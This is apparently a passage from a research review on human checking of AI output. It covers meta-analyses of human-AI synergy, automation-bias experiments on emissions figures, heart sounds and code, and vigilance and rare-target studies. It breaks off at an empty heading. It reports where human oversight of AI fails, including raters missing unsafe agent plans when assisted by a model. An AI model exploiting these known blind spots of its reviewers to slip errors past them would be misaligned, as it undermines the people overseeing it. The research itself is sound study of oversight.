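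A company can protect its reviewers by limiting how much they take on each day, but *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) shows that such a limit does not by itself stop the backlog from growing. If AI output grows at a steady percentage rate and review capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of output that humans review shrinks towards zero.

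## Pooled experiments comparing people, AI and the two together

The break-even rule requires a catch rate and a false-correction rate, which a company may not have. Experimenters don't need either rate if they give the same task to people alone, to an AI alone and to people working with the AI, then compare the scores. Hundreds of experiments have compared people with and without AI, with conflicting results. A meta-analysis pools such results to estimate the average effect and look for reasons why some experiments show gains and others show losses.

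### What the pooled numbers measure

Experiments measure performance in different units, such as percent correct, minutes or marks out of ten, so a meta-analysis has to put them on one scale. A common choice is Hedges' g, which is the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation (how widely scores spread around their average), reduced slightly when the samples are small. Suppose clerks working alone get 90% of invoices right on average and clerks with AI get 92.5% right, with a standard deviation of 5 points in each group. Then g is about 0.5, which by convention is a medium effect. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average clerk with AI does better than about 69% of clerks without it. If clerks' scores varied twice as much, the same gain of 2.5 points would give a g of only 0.25, so readers can't tell from g alone how many errors the AI prevented.

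A hospital that must have a doctor sign every report needs to know whether AI helps the doctor, which is augmentation. A company that could remove its clerk needs to compare the clerk and AI together with the AI alone. Synergy is close to this comparison, but its baseline is whichever of the two does better alone. If the clerk alone scores 90, the AI alone 70 and the pair 85, there is no synergy, but removing the clerk would lower the score from 85 to 70.

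### AutoAnalysis

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers in a meta-analysis that updates itself as new papers appear. The figures here come from the version of October 26, 2026. On average, people with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.53, 95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.61). Only 171 of the effects came from experiments that also tested the AI alone. In those, people with AI did worse on average than either the people alone or the AI alone, whichever was better (g = −0.35, 95% confidence interval −0.52 to −0.18).

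AI agents did nearly all the work. They started with 1,759 records from two databases and twelve earlier reviews, then followed citations forwards and backwards until they had 15,495. One agent read the titles and abstracts and kept 2,403. Another read the full papers, kept 420 and extracted the numbers. To qualify, a paper had to be in English, peer-reviewed, and report an experiment in which people and generative AI worked together on a task with a measurable result. The statistical model lets the true effect differ between experiments. It also groups results from the same experiment, because measurements of the same participants are not independent.

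The system is itself almost fully automated, with people checking samples of its output. Vaccaro and colleagues reviewed 30 papers at each stage and describe this as a sanity check. They also had an agent built on another company's model repeat 30 decisions per stage. The agent agreed with 90% of the screening decisions and 83% of the full-text decisions, and found no wrong mean, standard deviation or sample size in the papers whose numbers it checked. However, finding no errors in a sample of 30 papers is still compatible with errors in almost 10% of all papers, and the two models may miss the same errors.

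Removing the 8 outliers from the 54 experiments that tested for synergy leaves a smaller but still negative result (g = −0.20). Removing outliers from the augmentation experiments lowers g only from 0.53 to 0.45. However, the smaller augmentation experiments reported larger gains, which can happen when small studies with disappointing results go unpublished. One standard correction for such missing studies added none. The synergy experiments showed no significant sign of this publication bias.

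Vaccaro and colleagues also looked for moderators, which are features of an experiment associated with larger or smaller effects. The strongest predictor of how much AI helped people was which of the two did better alone, with people gaining far more when the AI did. This is almost inevitable, since a person who does a task poorly can improve just by copying a strong AI, and it gives no reason to add the person to the AI.

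Division of labour, where the person and the AI handle different parts of a task, was associated with more augmentation and better results on synergy. In the invoice software, the AI might read the figures while the clerk confirms that the goods arrived. This finding supports splitting the work more than adding a validation step, because a clerk who only confirms deliveries doesn't check the figures the AI read.

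Explanations from the AI were also associated with more augmentation. One radiology experiment suggests that the type of explanation matters. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), doctors who saw the model's standard output were 5 percentage points more accurate than doctors without AI, and those who saw a list of possible diagnoses were 2.5 points more accurate. Neither difference was statistically significant.

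All these moderator results are exploratory. Vaccaro and colleagues tested each feature separately and did not correct for multiple tests, so some associations could be due to chance or to other features of the same experiments. The link between division of labour and synergy is among the weaker ones (p = 0.031).

### When the person is the stronger partner

The same three researchers had found a similar pattern with older systems. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people and AI together did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two did better alone (g = −0.23).

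*Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (Margondai, Rader and colleagues, 2026) points out that most of those experiments used simple classifiers from before today's leading language models. *Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) notes that the 2024 analysis found no overall effect in either direction among its studies from 2022 and 2023, which hinted that the loss was disappearing. The newer result of −0.35 comes from almost entirely different papers and covers only generative AI. It suggests that the loss has not gone away, but the confidence intervals of the two meta-analyses overlap, so there is no good evidence that it has grown.

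The 2024 average combines two opposite effects. When people alone did better than the AI alone, the pair outperformed both (g = 0.46). When the AI alone did better, the pair did worse than the AI (g = −0.54). Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate this with one research team's experiments, which used the same interface and an AI that was right 73% of the time in both tasks. In classifying birds, people scored 81% alone and 90% with the AI. In spotting fake hotel reviews, people scored 55% alone and 69% with the AI, which was 4 points below the AI alone.

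They hypothesise that people who are good at a task also know when to overrule the AI. This skill would matter a great deal, because a person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input in more than 95% of the systems they studied. Recchia and colleagues offer a simpler explanation for the results of an earlier experiment, in which people chatting with a language model outscored both the model and people alone. The participants may have answered the questions they knew and accepted the model's answer to the rest. When Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the experiment, they found that on factual questions, participants who went beyond one exchange with the model were less likely to be right, so questioning it further probably did not produce the gain.

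That kind of advantage shrinks as models learn more. But some of what a clerk knows isn't general knowledge. A clerk who saw a half-empty delivery van has information that even a better model would lack unless somebody entered it into the system.

The type of task also mattered. When participants chose from fixed options, the human-AI pair did worse than the better of the two working alone (g = −0.27). When they created something open-ended, such as a text or an image, the pair did better (g = 0.19). That gain could be due to chance, but the difference between the two types of task was significant. Approving or rejecting an invoice is a fixed choice, while editing a drafted letter is closer to open-ended creation.

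Tests of synergy are slightly biased against the pair because they compare it with whichever partner scored higher, and that score tends to be an overestimate. If a person and an AI are equally good and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the higher score will on average be about 1.1 points too high. The bias hardly matters when one partner scores much higher than the other.

### From an average to a validation step

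Medical Economics reported on an essay in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026 which argued that having people correct AI's errors will probably make results worse where AI alone is consistently better than doctors alone. Margondai and colleagues likewise advise against adding people to a workflow merely to satisfy a rule. The split in the 2024 data supports both arguments. But the meta-analyses covered a broader question than whether a designer should keep an "approve" button.

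AutoAnalysis includes many ways of working with generative AI, from brainstorming with a chatbot to reviewing a finished draft, and most of the experiments did not test checking alone. Fewer than 9% of its effects come with an AI-alone comparison, and the experimenters who included one may have chosen tasks that the AI could do well. AutoAnalysis also counts completion time as performance, so some of the −0.35 could reflect people being slower than software, which a company already knows when it decides to pay for human checking.

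The results also vary widely. In AutoAnalysis, an estimated 93.8% of the variation in synergy results comes from real differences among experiments rather than chance (I² = 93.8%). The average of −0.35 is therefore compatible with a person improving the AI's results in many settings and making them much worse in many others.

Average accuracy also weights a rare, serious error the same as a trivial one. One experiment shows how much this can hide. In *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments*, Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) had 66 law students check debt-collection cases in which the creditor had asked to win because the debtor never responded. Half the students saw an AI's recommendation on each of seven legal requirements, with citations to the relevant lines of the file.

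One requirement was that the creditor must not ask for more than the original complaint did. With the AI's help, students' accuracy on this requirement rose only from 90% to 91%, but students with the AI rejected 17 of the 18 excessive requests, while unaided students rejected 11. The AI alone was 93% accurate on this requirement, so a court that looked only at accuracy would choose full automation without knowing how many of the 18 excessive requests the AI would have let through.

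On the other six requirements, students with the AI scored one to three points above the AI alone. None of these differences was statistically significant, so the experiment clearly shows augmentation but does not establish whether there was synergy.

### A trial where checking helped and one where it hurt

The most useful trials for a designer compare an AI's unedited output with the same output after a person has checked it. Takayama, Sado and colleagues (2026) did this in *Evaluating an LLM-assisted workflow for clinical documentation*, a small randomized trial at Kyoto University Hospital. Seventeen eye doctors wrote discharge summaries and referral letters for six simulated patients. Eight edited drafts from a language model, nine wrote from scratch, and the unedited drafts served as a third group. Specialists rated each document's overall quality out of 10 without knowing which group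 it came from.

Editing by doctors raised the average score of the AI drafts from 6.0 to 7.8 for summaries and from 5.3 to 8.0 for referrals. Doctors writing alone averaged 6.9 for summaries and 6.8 for referrals, so the edited drafts scored higher on both, although the difference for summaries could be chance. Editing took about a minute less per summary than writing from scratch and about a minute more per referral, but neither difference was significant.

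The trial directly tests a validation step, but it is small. Only one specialist rated each case, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The drafts came from Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which the hospital's software used because it was small and fast. A stronger model would have left the doctors less to fix. Another 2026 study, *Physician-revised AI-generated drafts are associated with higher ratings of written explanations*, had a similar result for texts about end-of-life care. Readers rated AI drafts revised by doctors above both unrevised drafts and texts that doctors wrote alone.

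Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) report a contrary case in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*. They collected 35,613 judgements from 416 online raters on 3,957 questions, which included checking facts, spotting deception and deciding whether an agent's plan was unsafe. In one version, raters saw three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, each with a short rationale, and chose the final answer. The most common answer among three raters was right 61.7% of the time, compared with 65.3% for Sonnet alone and 62.5% for raters without any AI.

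The small overall change is the net result of two larger ones. With Sonnet's help, raters' accuracy rose by 7.3 points on questions that Sonnet alone got right, but fell from 36.7% to 20.6% on questions it got wrong. These figures imply that assisted raters corrected about a fifth of Sonnet's errors but replaced about 16% of its correct answers with wrong ones. By the break-even rule, raters who perform at those rates would reduce errors only for an AI that is wrong more than about 44% of the time, and Sonnet was wrong on about 35% of the questions. Sonnet's help also reduced the share of unsafe plans that raters recognised from 90% to 81%.

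This is a less direct test than the one in Kyoto. The raters did not see which candidate Sonnet preferred, and the comparison between groups is observational. On two of the eight sets of questions, Sonnet could search the web when it worked alone but not when it prepared suggestions for the raters. On one of those sets, the suggestions lowered the raters' accuracy by 26 points.

A second version used Google's Gemini to split each question into parts, with most of the answers usually filled in for the rater to review. The raters scored 64.5% with this version, about one percentage point more than Gemini alone.

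An older trial shows a much larger loss. *Augmentation or erosion?* (2026), a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a trial published in 2024 in which Goh and colleagues gave 50 doctors difficult diagnostic cases. GPT-4 alone scored far above the doctors, and giving them access to it hardly improved their scores. The doctors could consult the model as they liked, so this trial did not test a validation step either.

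| Trial | People alone | AI alone | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takayama and colleagues, summaries (out of 10) | 6.9 | 6.0 | 7.8 |
| Takayama and colleagues, referrals (out of 10) | 6.8 | 5.3 | 8.0 |
| Shi and colleagues, three candidates from Sonnet | 62.5% | 65.3% | 61.7% |
| Shi and colleagues, parts filled in by Gemini | 62.5% | 63.4% | 64.5% |
| Goh and colleagues, diagnosis with GPT-4 | 74% | 92% | 76% |

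The rows mostly follow the 2024 split. The Kyoto doctors were better than their AI and improved its work, whereas Goh's doctors were much worse than GPT-4 and still fell far short of it when they used it. The Gemini row and the court experiment fit less well. In both, the AI did better than unaided people, but people working with the AI still roughly matched or slightly beat it.

### How much people could add

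People and AI often fail on different questions, so combining their answers could improve accuracy. In the experiment by Shi and colleagues, unaided raters were right and Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Someone who always knew which of the two to believe would have scored 78%, almost 13 points more than Sonnet alone. The researchers tried 260 ways of using confidence scores to choose between the human and AI answers. Even with the best rule for each, the average result was 0.3 points below the better single source.

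Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, found much the same with the smaller model GPT-5-mini. Choosing between its answers and people's raised accuracy from 68.9% to 69.3%. They also showed people the model's two most likely answers to the questions on which it was least confident. People's accuracy rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, compared with 37.7% for the model alone, a difference of less than one question out of the 122 tested. People gained 17.4 points on questions the model had right and 5.3 points, which was not statistically significant, on those it had wrong.

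Part of the difficulty is that the model's confidence was distributed similarly across its right and wrong answers, so it was little help in deciding when to ask a person. Sonnet's stated confidence was somewhat more informative in the experiment by Shi and colleagues. When a right answer was compared with a wrong one, confidence was higher for the right answer about 73% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance.

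## Experiments on automation bias in checking data, diagnoses and code

Averages over hundreds of experiments show that people often fail to correct an AI, but don't show which errors people miss or why. To find out, researchers give reviewers work in which every error is known and count how many the reviewers catch. They have done this with figures from company reports, recordings of heartbeats and program code.

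### Checking figures against a table

The experiment closest to the invoice clerk's job is also the largest. Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in the Loop*, paid 2,784 crowdworkers in the United States to check greenhouse gas figures, supposedly produced by an AI, against tables from company reports. The researchers had written the figures themselves, imitating mistakes that language models had made on similar tables, so they could control what kind of error appeared and where.

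Each participant checked ten tables. The first three were meant to give a good or bad first impression of the AI, so the results come from the other seven. Four of those seven came with a wrong figure.

| Figure attributed to the AI | Share of participants who judged it correctly |
|---|---|
| Wrong: a typing error, such as two confused digits | 82% |
| Wrong: copied from the cell for another year or category | about 77% |
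| Wrong: does not meet the definition of the category | 31% |
| Right: but only a specialist would know why | 21% |

A reviewer can catch a typing error or a figure from the wrong cell by comparing it with the table. To catch a definition error, participants also had to apply the rules at the bottom of every screen about what counts as a valid figure. An invoice clerk has the same problem when the AI copies a total correctly but the ledger needs the amount before tax.

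The last row comes from a BlackBerry report, where the answer depended on the difference between two ways of counting emissions from purchased electricity. The AI's figure was correct, but about four in five participants rejected it. Participants did worse than chance both here and on the error of definition.

Participants judged about 67% of the seven figures correctly. If the wrong figures included one typing error, one wrong year, one wrong category and one error of definition, participants caught about two thirds of the wrong figures and rejected about a third of the right ones. Even if such reviewers repaired every error they caught, by the break-even rule they would reduce errors only when the AI gets more than about a third of its figures wrong. Most of these false corrections came from the BlackBerry table. Without it, the false-correction rate would be about 10% and the break-even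 point about 13%, so a company could gain a lot by sending a few specialist items to someone else.

### Effort, first impressions, pay and attitudes

Beck and colleagues also required half of the participants to type in the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to type missed more of the wrong figures but also rejected fewer of the right ones.

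The effect on accuracy is less clear. In a simple comparison, the group that had to type was slightly more accurate, at 68% against 66% (p = 0.028), but there was no difference in a regression that adjusted for participants' age, sex, ethnicity, attitudes and time on the task. The abstract of the 2026 journal version of *Bias in the Loop*, in the *Harvard Data Science Review*, again reports fewer corrections and more wrong acceptances, and does not mention a gain in accuracy.

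The simple comparison deserves some weight because the researchers assigned people to the two groups at random. Adjusting for time is questionable because typing a value takes time, so the adjustment could remove part of the effect. But even a real gain of two points would mean only one more correct judgement for every seven people. The size of the gain also depends on the AI's error rate, and four in seven figures were wrong here, far more than in most software a company would put into use. The catch rate, which fell, is more relevant to a designer who worries about missed errors.

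Beck and colleagues suggest having one group judge the figures and another correct those that the first group rejects. The invoice software could let the clerk reject a draft with one click and then send it to a colleague to correct.

Participants who began with three wrong figures did about as well on the next seven as those who began with three right ones. They may have judged each figure separately, or arrived with an opinion of AI too firm for three figures to change. Many may also have missed the early errors, and so had no reason to become more suspicious.

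A bonus made no difference either, but it was a weak incentive. The researchers paid participants £1.95 and offered the most accurate tenth another £0.75, so the bonus averaged 7.5 pence per participant.

Attitudes to AI mattered more. A week before the task, 1,230 of the participants answered six questions about AI and automation. Those with a more favourable view missed more wrong figures and were less accurate overall, and the regression confirmed this. Sceptical participants caught more errors but also rejected more correct figures. Beck and colleagues call attitudes the strongest predictor of performance and point out that AI researchers, who probably like AI more than most people, may miss errors when they evaluate their own systems. Researchers cannot assign attitudes at random, so something else about the sceptics could explain their results.

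The experiment had no group that worked without suggestions, so it can't show how many of the missed errors were due to the AI's figure and how many were mistakes participants would have made anyway. Ten tables are also too few to show how checking declines over a long session, and professional accountants would probably have done better on the definitions.

### Heart sounds and a failing AI

Doctors also miss errors, despite having training that crowdworkers lack. *Augmenting Medical Diagnosis Decisions* (2020) cites a 2004 study by Alberdi and colleagues in which experienced physicians reading mammograms failed to overrule wrong advice from a computer in 33% to 48% of cases. In a 2003 study by Tsai and colleagues, correct advice made physicians more accurate at reading electrocardiograms than they were without help, and wrong advice made them far less accurate.

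A more recent trial tested whether doctors notice when an accurate AI system begins to malfunction, as might happen after a faulty update. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) had 48 German-speaking participants listen to 40 heartbeat recordings and classify each as normal or abnormal. The paper describes the participants as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. All participants learned at the start that the AI had been 96% accurate in validation.

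The researchers then made the AI less accurate in steps. Its advice was right on nine of the first ten recordings, six of the next ten, five of the ten after that and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also showed a picture of the sound from a different recording, as another clue that something was broken.

Participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block they did worse than the AI would have done alone. In the other three they did better than the AI but worse than unaided participants, so there was no synergy in any block and no augmentation once the AI began to fail. All the advice in the last block was wrong, so participants caught 58% of the AI's errors there, compared with the 50% expected from random guessing.

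Afterwards, only 6 of the 48 participants mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed a decline.

Half of the participants classified each recording before they saw the AI's advice and could then revise their answer, a form of cognitive forcing. Schlicker and colleagues expected this group to overrule wrong advice more often. But in the last block, this group was right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for the group that saw the advice first.

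In the answer-first group, participants' initial answers did not get significantly worse as the AI failed, and from the second block on they were more accurate than their final answers. Participants had often heard and classified the sound correctly, then changed their answer to match the AI's.

Chance could explain the gap between 52% and 65%, which has a standard error of about 7 points because each group had 24 people and scores varied widely. The overall pattern across the four blocks did differ significantly between the groups (p = 0.037). The trial therefore offers no support for answering first, but it doesn't establish that answering first does harm. Other tests of cognitive forcing have used different tasks.

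Participants also rated their confidence in each answer and, after every fifth recording, their trust in the AI. Both ratings fell by a little over a third of a point on a five-point scale, but confidence fell sooner. People in the answer-first group became less sure of their initial answers even though those answers were as good as before. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that participants doubted themselves when they disagreed with the AI. The AI's advertised 96% accuracy may have encouraged this.

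A real fault would rarely take an AI from 90% to 0% within 40 cases. It might come and go or affect only some patients, which would make it harder to notice, but a doctor could get clues from the patient that the recordings did not provide. Every participant saw the blocks in the same order, so tiredness or practice may also have affected the results. The researchers changed both the advice and the picture in the last block, so it isn't clear which confused people.

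Schlicker and colleagues want hospitals and developers, who can watch for shifts across thousands of patients, to share the job of detecting faults. In the invoice software, the equivalent would be a weekly count of the drafts that clerks change. A sudden rise may reveal a faulty update before any one clerk has seen enough bad drafts to suspect it. But the count will not rise if clerks accept the faulty drafts, so the company still has to audit a sample of accepted ones.

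### Drafted messages and notes

A doctor reviewing an AI-drafted reply to a patient has no single right answer to compare it with. Schlicker and colleagues cite a 2025 study of AI in patient messaging by Biro and colleagues as further evidence that physicians cannot be relied on to detect and correct an AI's errors.

Most research on AI-drafted messages has not measured how often reviewers catch errors. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies from 2023 to 2025, many of which asked people to rate the drafts for clarity or empathy. In hospital pilots, clinicians used few of the drafts and edited nearly all of those they used. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the logs of 75 health professionals in New York and found that they had used 19.4% of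 the drafts.

The other 80% is not good evidence of careful checking, because a clinician may discard a draft that is wrong, too long or unnecessary. The New York system wrote a draft for every message, and most of those messages never received a reply. An edit doesn't show that the clinician found an error either, since someone can shorten the second paragraph and overlook a wrong dose in the first. An experiment avoids this problem by planting a wrong dose and checking whether clinicians catch it.

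*For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare, reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in speech-recognition notes from 63.6% to 7.8%. Misheard words are often easy to spot because they make no sense in context. Omissions may be much harder to spot, because the reviewer has to remember what the patient mentioned and notice that it is missing. Text from a language model reads smoothly even when something is missing, so review may remove a smaller share of errors from AI-drafted messages.

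### Complex code and provenance labels

On code review sites such as GitHub, someone can respond to a reviewer's comment on a passage of code with a proposed revision, which others accept or reject with a single action. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (2026) describes an experiment on this feature in which 385 participants each reviewed a set of code changes and decided whether to accept a proposed revision. The researchers varied the complexity of the code and whether a label attributed the revision to a person or an AI, and took account of whether the revision was correct.

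Participants accepted wrong revisions more often when the code was complex. The label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions, and there was no good evidence that it changed the effect of complexity. The researchers had expected people to use mental shortcuts when code was hard to follow, and accepting a ready-made revision is an easy shortcut regardless of who wrote it.

A smaller experiment supported the use of labels. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, most of them students, three small Java programs with 12 bugs in total. GitHub Copilot, an AI coding assistant, had written the faulty parts. Participants had 20 minutes per program to find and repair the bugs, and could use Copilot themselves. The researchers told half of them that Copilot had written the code.

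The informed group fixed 58% of the 12 bugs and the uninformed group 45% (p = 0.042). The informed group did better on eight bugs, worse on one and equally well on three. An eye tracker showed that they spent longer looking at the screen with a steady gaze, and they reported more effort. They also seemed to search the code more, using functions that trace a piece of code to its origin 4.6 times per program, compared with 2.8 for the uninformed group, but this difference could be due to chance (p = 0.078).

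Labelling code as AI-generated can only help if reviewers would not have guessed its origin. Of the 14 uninformed participants, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI wrote the code, even though one bug gave a lion feathers. People who know that some of the work is AI-generated do somewhat better. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* summarises a study of patient messages by Kaur and colleagues, in which participants recognised 73% of the AI's messages but only 50% of those written by doctors.

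The results of the two experiments on code conflict less than they seem to. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026) compares them and concludes that the effect of a label depends on the task and on what the researchers measure. Tang's participants knew they had to repair faulty code and had time to run it, trace it and rewrite it, so if the label made them more suspicious, they could search for longer. Participants in the larger experiment had to accept or reject a proposal, and a warning to be careful does little to help a reviewer who can't follow complex code.

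The label may also have been more informative in Tang's experiment. Twenty of the 28 participants had never used Copilot, and the code contained mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make. Several participants said they would check the logic of AI-written code more closely and worry less about its syntax, which is a useful way to find such mistakes. Developers who see AI-written code every day may already check all code that way. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns that reviewers may stop noticing a label once nearly every change has it.

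Chance is another possible explanation. Small experiments that reach statistical significance tend to overestimate the effect, and Tang and colleagues made many comparisons. A true improvement of a few points could show up as 13 points in a study of 28 people and go undetected in a study where 385 people each made one decision. The informed group also seemed to use Copilot more often while repairing the code (p = 0.093), so some of its advantage may have come from the AI's help rather than from better checking.

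Tang and colleagues also did not measure false corrections, because every part that participants had to check contained a bug. This matters because labelling code as machine-generated can make reviewers reject more correct code as well as more faulty code. They cite a 2020 experiment by Huang and colleagues in which participants were less likely to accept pull requests that seemed to come from a machine.

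These experiments give a team little reason to expect that labelling AI-written code will alone lead reviewers to catch more bugs, particularly in complex code. Labels are still easy to add and have other uses, such as tracing the origin of a fault later.

### Trust, knowledge and effort

A clerk may approve a wrong invoice because they trusted the AI's figure more than their own reading, because they didn't know that the ledger needs the amount before tax, or because they had a doubt but found it quicker to approve the draft than to look up the right figure. The log shows the same approval in each case, but the remedies are different. Training helps a clerk who doesn't know the rule but not one who knows it and doesn't make the effort to check.

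The BlackBerry table gives the clearest evidence that participants made errors because they knew too little. Those who rejected a correct figure can't have trusted the AI too much, and they weren't saving themselves work, because rejecting a figure took at least as much effort as accepting it. The definition error is harder to interpret because the rules were on the screen. Some of the 69% who missed it may have misunderstood the rules, and others may not have read them.

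People can also lack knowledge without realising it. In *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard*, Spinellis (2026) argues that programmers who write code find out quickly if they don't understand the system, because their changes won't work. Someone who reviews an AI's change that has already passed its automatic tests gets no such warning, and may approve it sincerely believing they understand it. Spinellis supports this with psychological research in which people overestimated how well they could explain everyday devices, though that research did not involve code review. Such a reviewer would not respond to a reminder to check carefully, because they think they already have.

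The best evidence on the effect of effort comes from Beck and colleagues, who required some participants to type in a correct value when they rejected a figure. They assigned this requirement at random, so the two groups should have had the same knowledge and trust in AI on average, and the fall in rejections must have come from the extra work. However, the requirement added work to rejecting a figure, not to checking it. The experiment on complex code made checking harder, but complex code takes both more effort and more knowledge to review, so its results cannot separate the two.

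A bonus could in principle distinguish laziness from lack of knowledge, since it can increase effort but not knowledge. The bonus in Beck's experiment had no effect, which fits the researchers' view that participants were already trying hard. But it averaged only 7.5 pence, so the result doesn't rule out laziness.

The heart-sound trial isolates the influence of the AI's advice better than the others. Participants in the answer-first group classified each recording before seeing the advice, so when they changed a right answer to a wrong one, it was because of the advice and not a lack of knowledge or effort. It is debatable whether this was too much trust in the AI, because their confidence in themselves fell sooner than their trust in the AI. If self-doubt is the main problem, showing doctors how accurate their unaided answers have been might help more than warning them about the AI.

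It is harder to tell why participants missed bugs in Tang's experiment. The researchers changed only what participants believed about the code's origin, which suggests that the uninformed group missed some bugs through misplaced trust. But the informed group also worked harder and had a better idea of where to look, so all three causes may have contributed.

Experiments that include correct work can show whether reviewers have become better at spotting errors or only more suspicious. A reviewer who learns the rules should catch more errors without rejecting more correct work, while one who merely becomes suspicious will catch more errors but also reject more correct work, as Beck's sceptics did. Their suspicion helped because four of the seven figures were wrong, but it could easily do more harm than good with an AI that is wrong 2% of the time. If suspicion raised a clerk's catch rate from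 60% to 70% and the false-correction rate from 2% to 4%, the clerk would repair about 2 more errors in 1,000 invoices but spoil about 20 more correct drafts.

A company could find out why its reviewers miss errors by running a small experiment. It could mix 100 invoices that the AI got wrong with others it got right, then randomly assign clerks either to review the AI's drafts or to enter the invoices without seeing a draft. Suppose the reviewers catch 60 of the 100 errors, while the other clerks enter 85 of the same invoices correctly. Of the 40 errors the reviewers miss, 25 are due to the draft. The other 15 are probably in invoices that are too hard for the clerks or too badly scanned, and more training or a specialist might help with those.

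Another group could reject drafts with one click and leave the corrections to someone else. If this group catches 70 errors, the effort of correcting drafts accounts for about 10 of the 25, and the company can fix that by changing the software. The other 15 would be errors that clerks can recognise on their own but accept from the AI, even when they can reject a draft with one click.

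## Review fatigue in experiments and in records of approval prompts

The experiments on company reports and heart sounds were short and included many wrong AI answers. In practice, an accounts clerk may review 150 drafts in a day, nearly all of them correct, and a programmer may answer hundreds of permission prompts. Psychologists studied how people cope with such work long before language models existed, first with radar operators and later with baggage screeners, radiologists and doctors who receive computer alerts.

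### Long watches

In 1943 the Royal Air Force asked Norman Mackworth to find out why its airborne radar operators were missing German submarines. He simulated the job in a laboratory by having people watch a clock hand move in regular steps for up to two hours and report its rare double jumps. Accuracy dropped steeply in the first half hour and then declined more slowly, according to *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* (Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues, 2025). *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025) reports that a phone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance reduced or removed the decline, but urging people to be especially attentive had no effect. Telling tired clerks to concentrate may not work either.

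Someone who reports fewer jumps may have become worse at telling a jump from a normal step, or may want to be surer before reporting one. Signal detection theory separates these explanations by counting false alarms as well as misses. A person who has only raised their threshold will also give fewer false alarms. The difference matters in review because a reviewer's false alarms are false corrections.

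Take the clerk who catches 60% of errors, repairs 90% of those and spoils 2% of correct drafts. Suppose the catch rate has fallen to 40% by mid-afternoon. If the clerk has become worse at telling right drafts from wrong ones, the false-correction rate might stay at 2%. If the clerk has only raised the threshold for changing a draft, the standard model implies that the false-correction rate falls to about 0.5%. (The model assumes that the suspicion aroused by right and wrong drafts follows two bell curves of equal width.)

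| Errors per 1,000 invoices | AI wrong on 10% | AI wrong on 2% |
|---|---|---|
| No review | 100 | 20 |
| Alert clerk | 64 | 29 |
| Tired clerk with a higher threshold | 69 | 18 |
| Tired clerk with lower sensitivity | 82 | 32 |

With the more accurate AI, a tired clerk who changes very little leaves fewer errors than an alert one, because the alert clerk introduces errors into more drafts than they correct. But the tired clerk misses about 13 of the AI's 20 errors, compared with 9 for the alert clerk, which is worse if one of those errors sends money to a fraudster.

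Researchers have disagreed about the explanation since 1963, when one team attributed the decline to a higher threshold and another to lower sensitivity. Klein and Feltmate describe an early suggestion that sensitivity falls more when items arrive quickly, and recent doubts about whether it falls much at all. People may also stop looking for a while. A clerk who approves every third draft unread catches a third fewer errors and spoils a third fewer correct drafts, so the break-even point stays the same but the review achieves less.

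### Rare errors

The clock hand's double jump lasts only a moment, but a draft invoice stays on the screen until the clerk moves on. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* makes the same distinction between vigilance tests and the work of radiologists and airport screeners, who can look at an image for as long as they like but still miss more targets when targets are rare.

When Wolfe and colleagues cut the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% in simulated baggage screening, the share of targets that people missed rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. One reason, described in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, is that people who nearly always answer "nothing there" get into the habit of giving that answer quickly, sometimes before they find a target that is present.

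Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to a hospital screening service's normal work, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read all 100 in a session where half the cases showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher percentage of the cancers during normal work than in the later session, even though the images were the same.

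A company that tests its clerks on a batch where half the drafts are wrong will therefore probably overestimate the share of errors they catch in ordinary work. Beck's participants, who saw four wrong figures in seven, may have been more alert than reviewers of a good AI would be. The catch rate may also fall each time an upgrade to the AI makes errors rarer.

*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) found that people labelling data for AI systems missed a larger share of targets as targets became rarer. They also gave fewer false alarms, which fits better with a higher threshold for flagging items. Combining several people's judgements usually reduced both kinds of error. It did not reduce misses in one condition where only 10% of items were targets, because individuals missed more than half of them. If three people each miss 55% of targets independently,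 a majority vote will miss about 57%. Participants labelled the items themselves instead of checking an AI's labels, so the study is only indirect evidence about review.

The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including slower responses and a second searcher, and only one increased detection of rare targets. That remedy inserted bursts of frequent targets with feedback, and it also increased false alarms.

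### Frequent alerts

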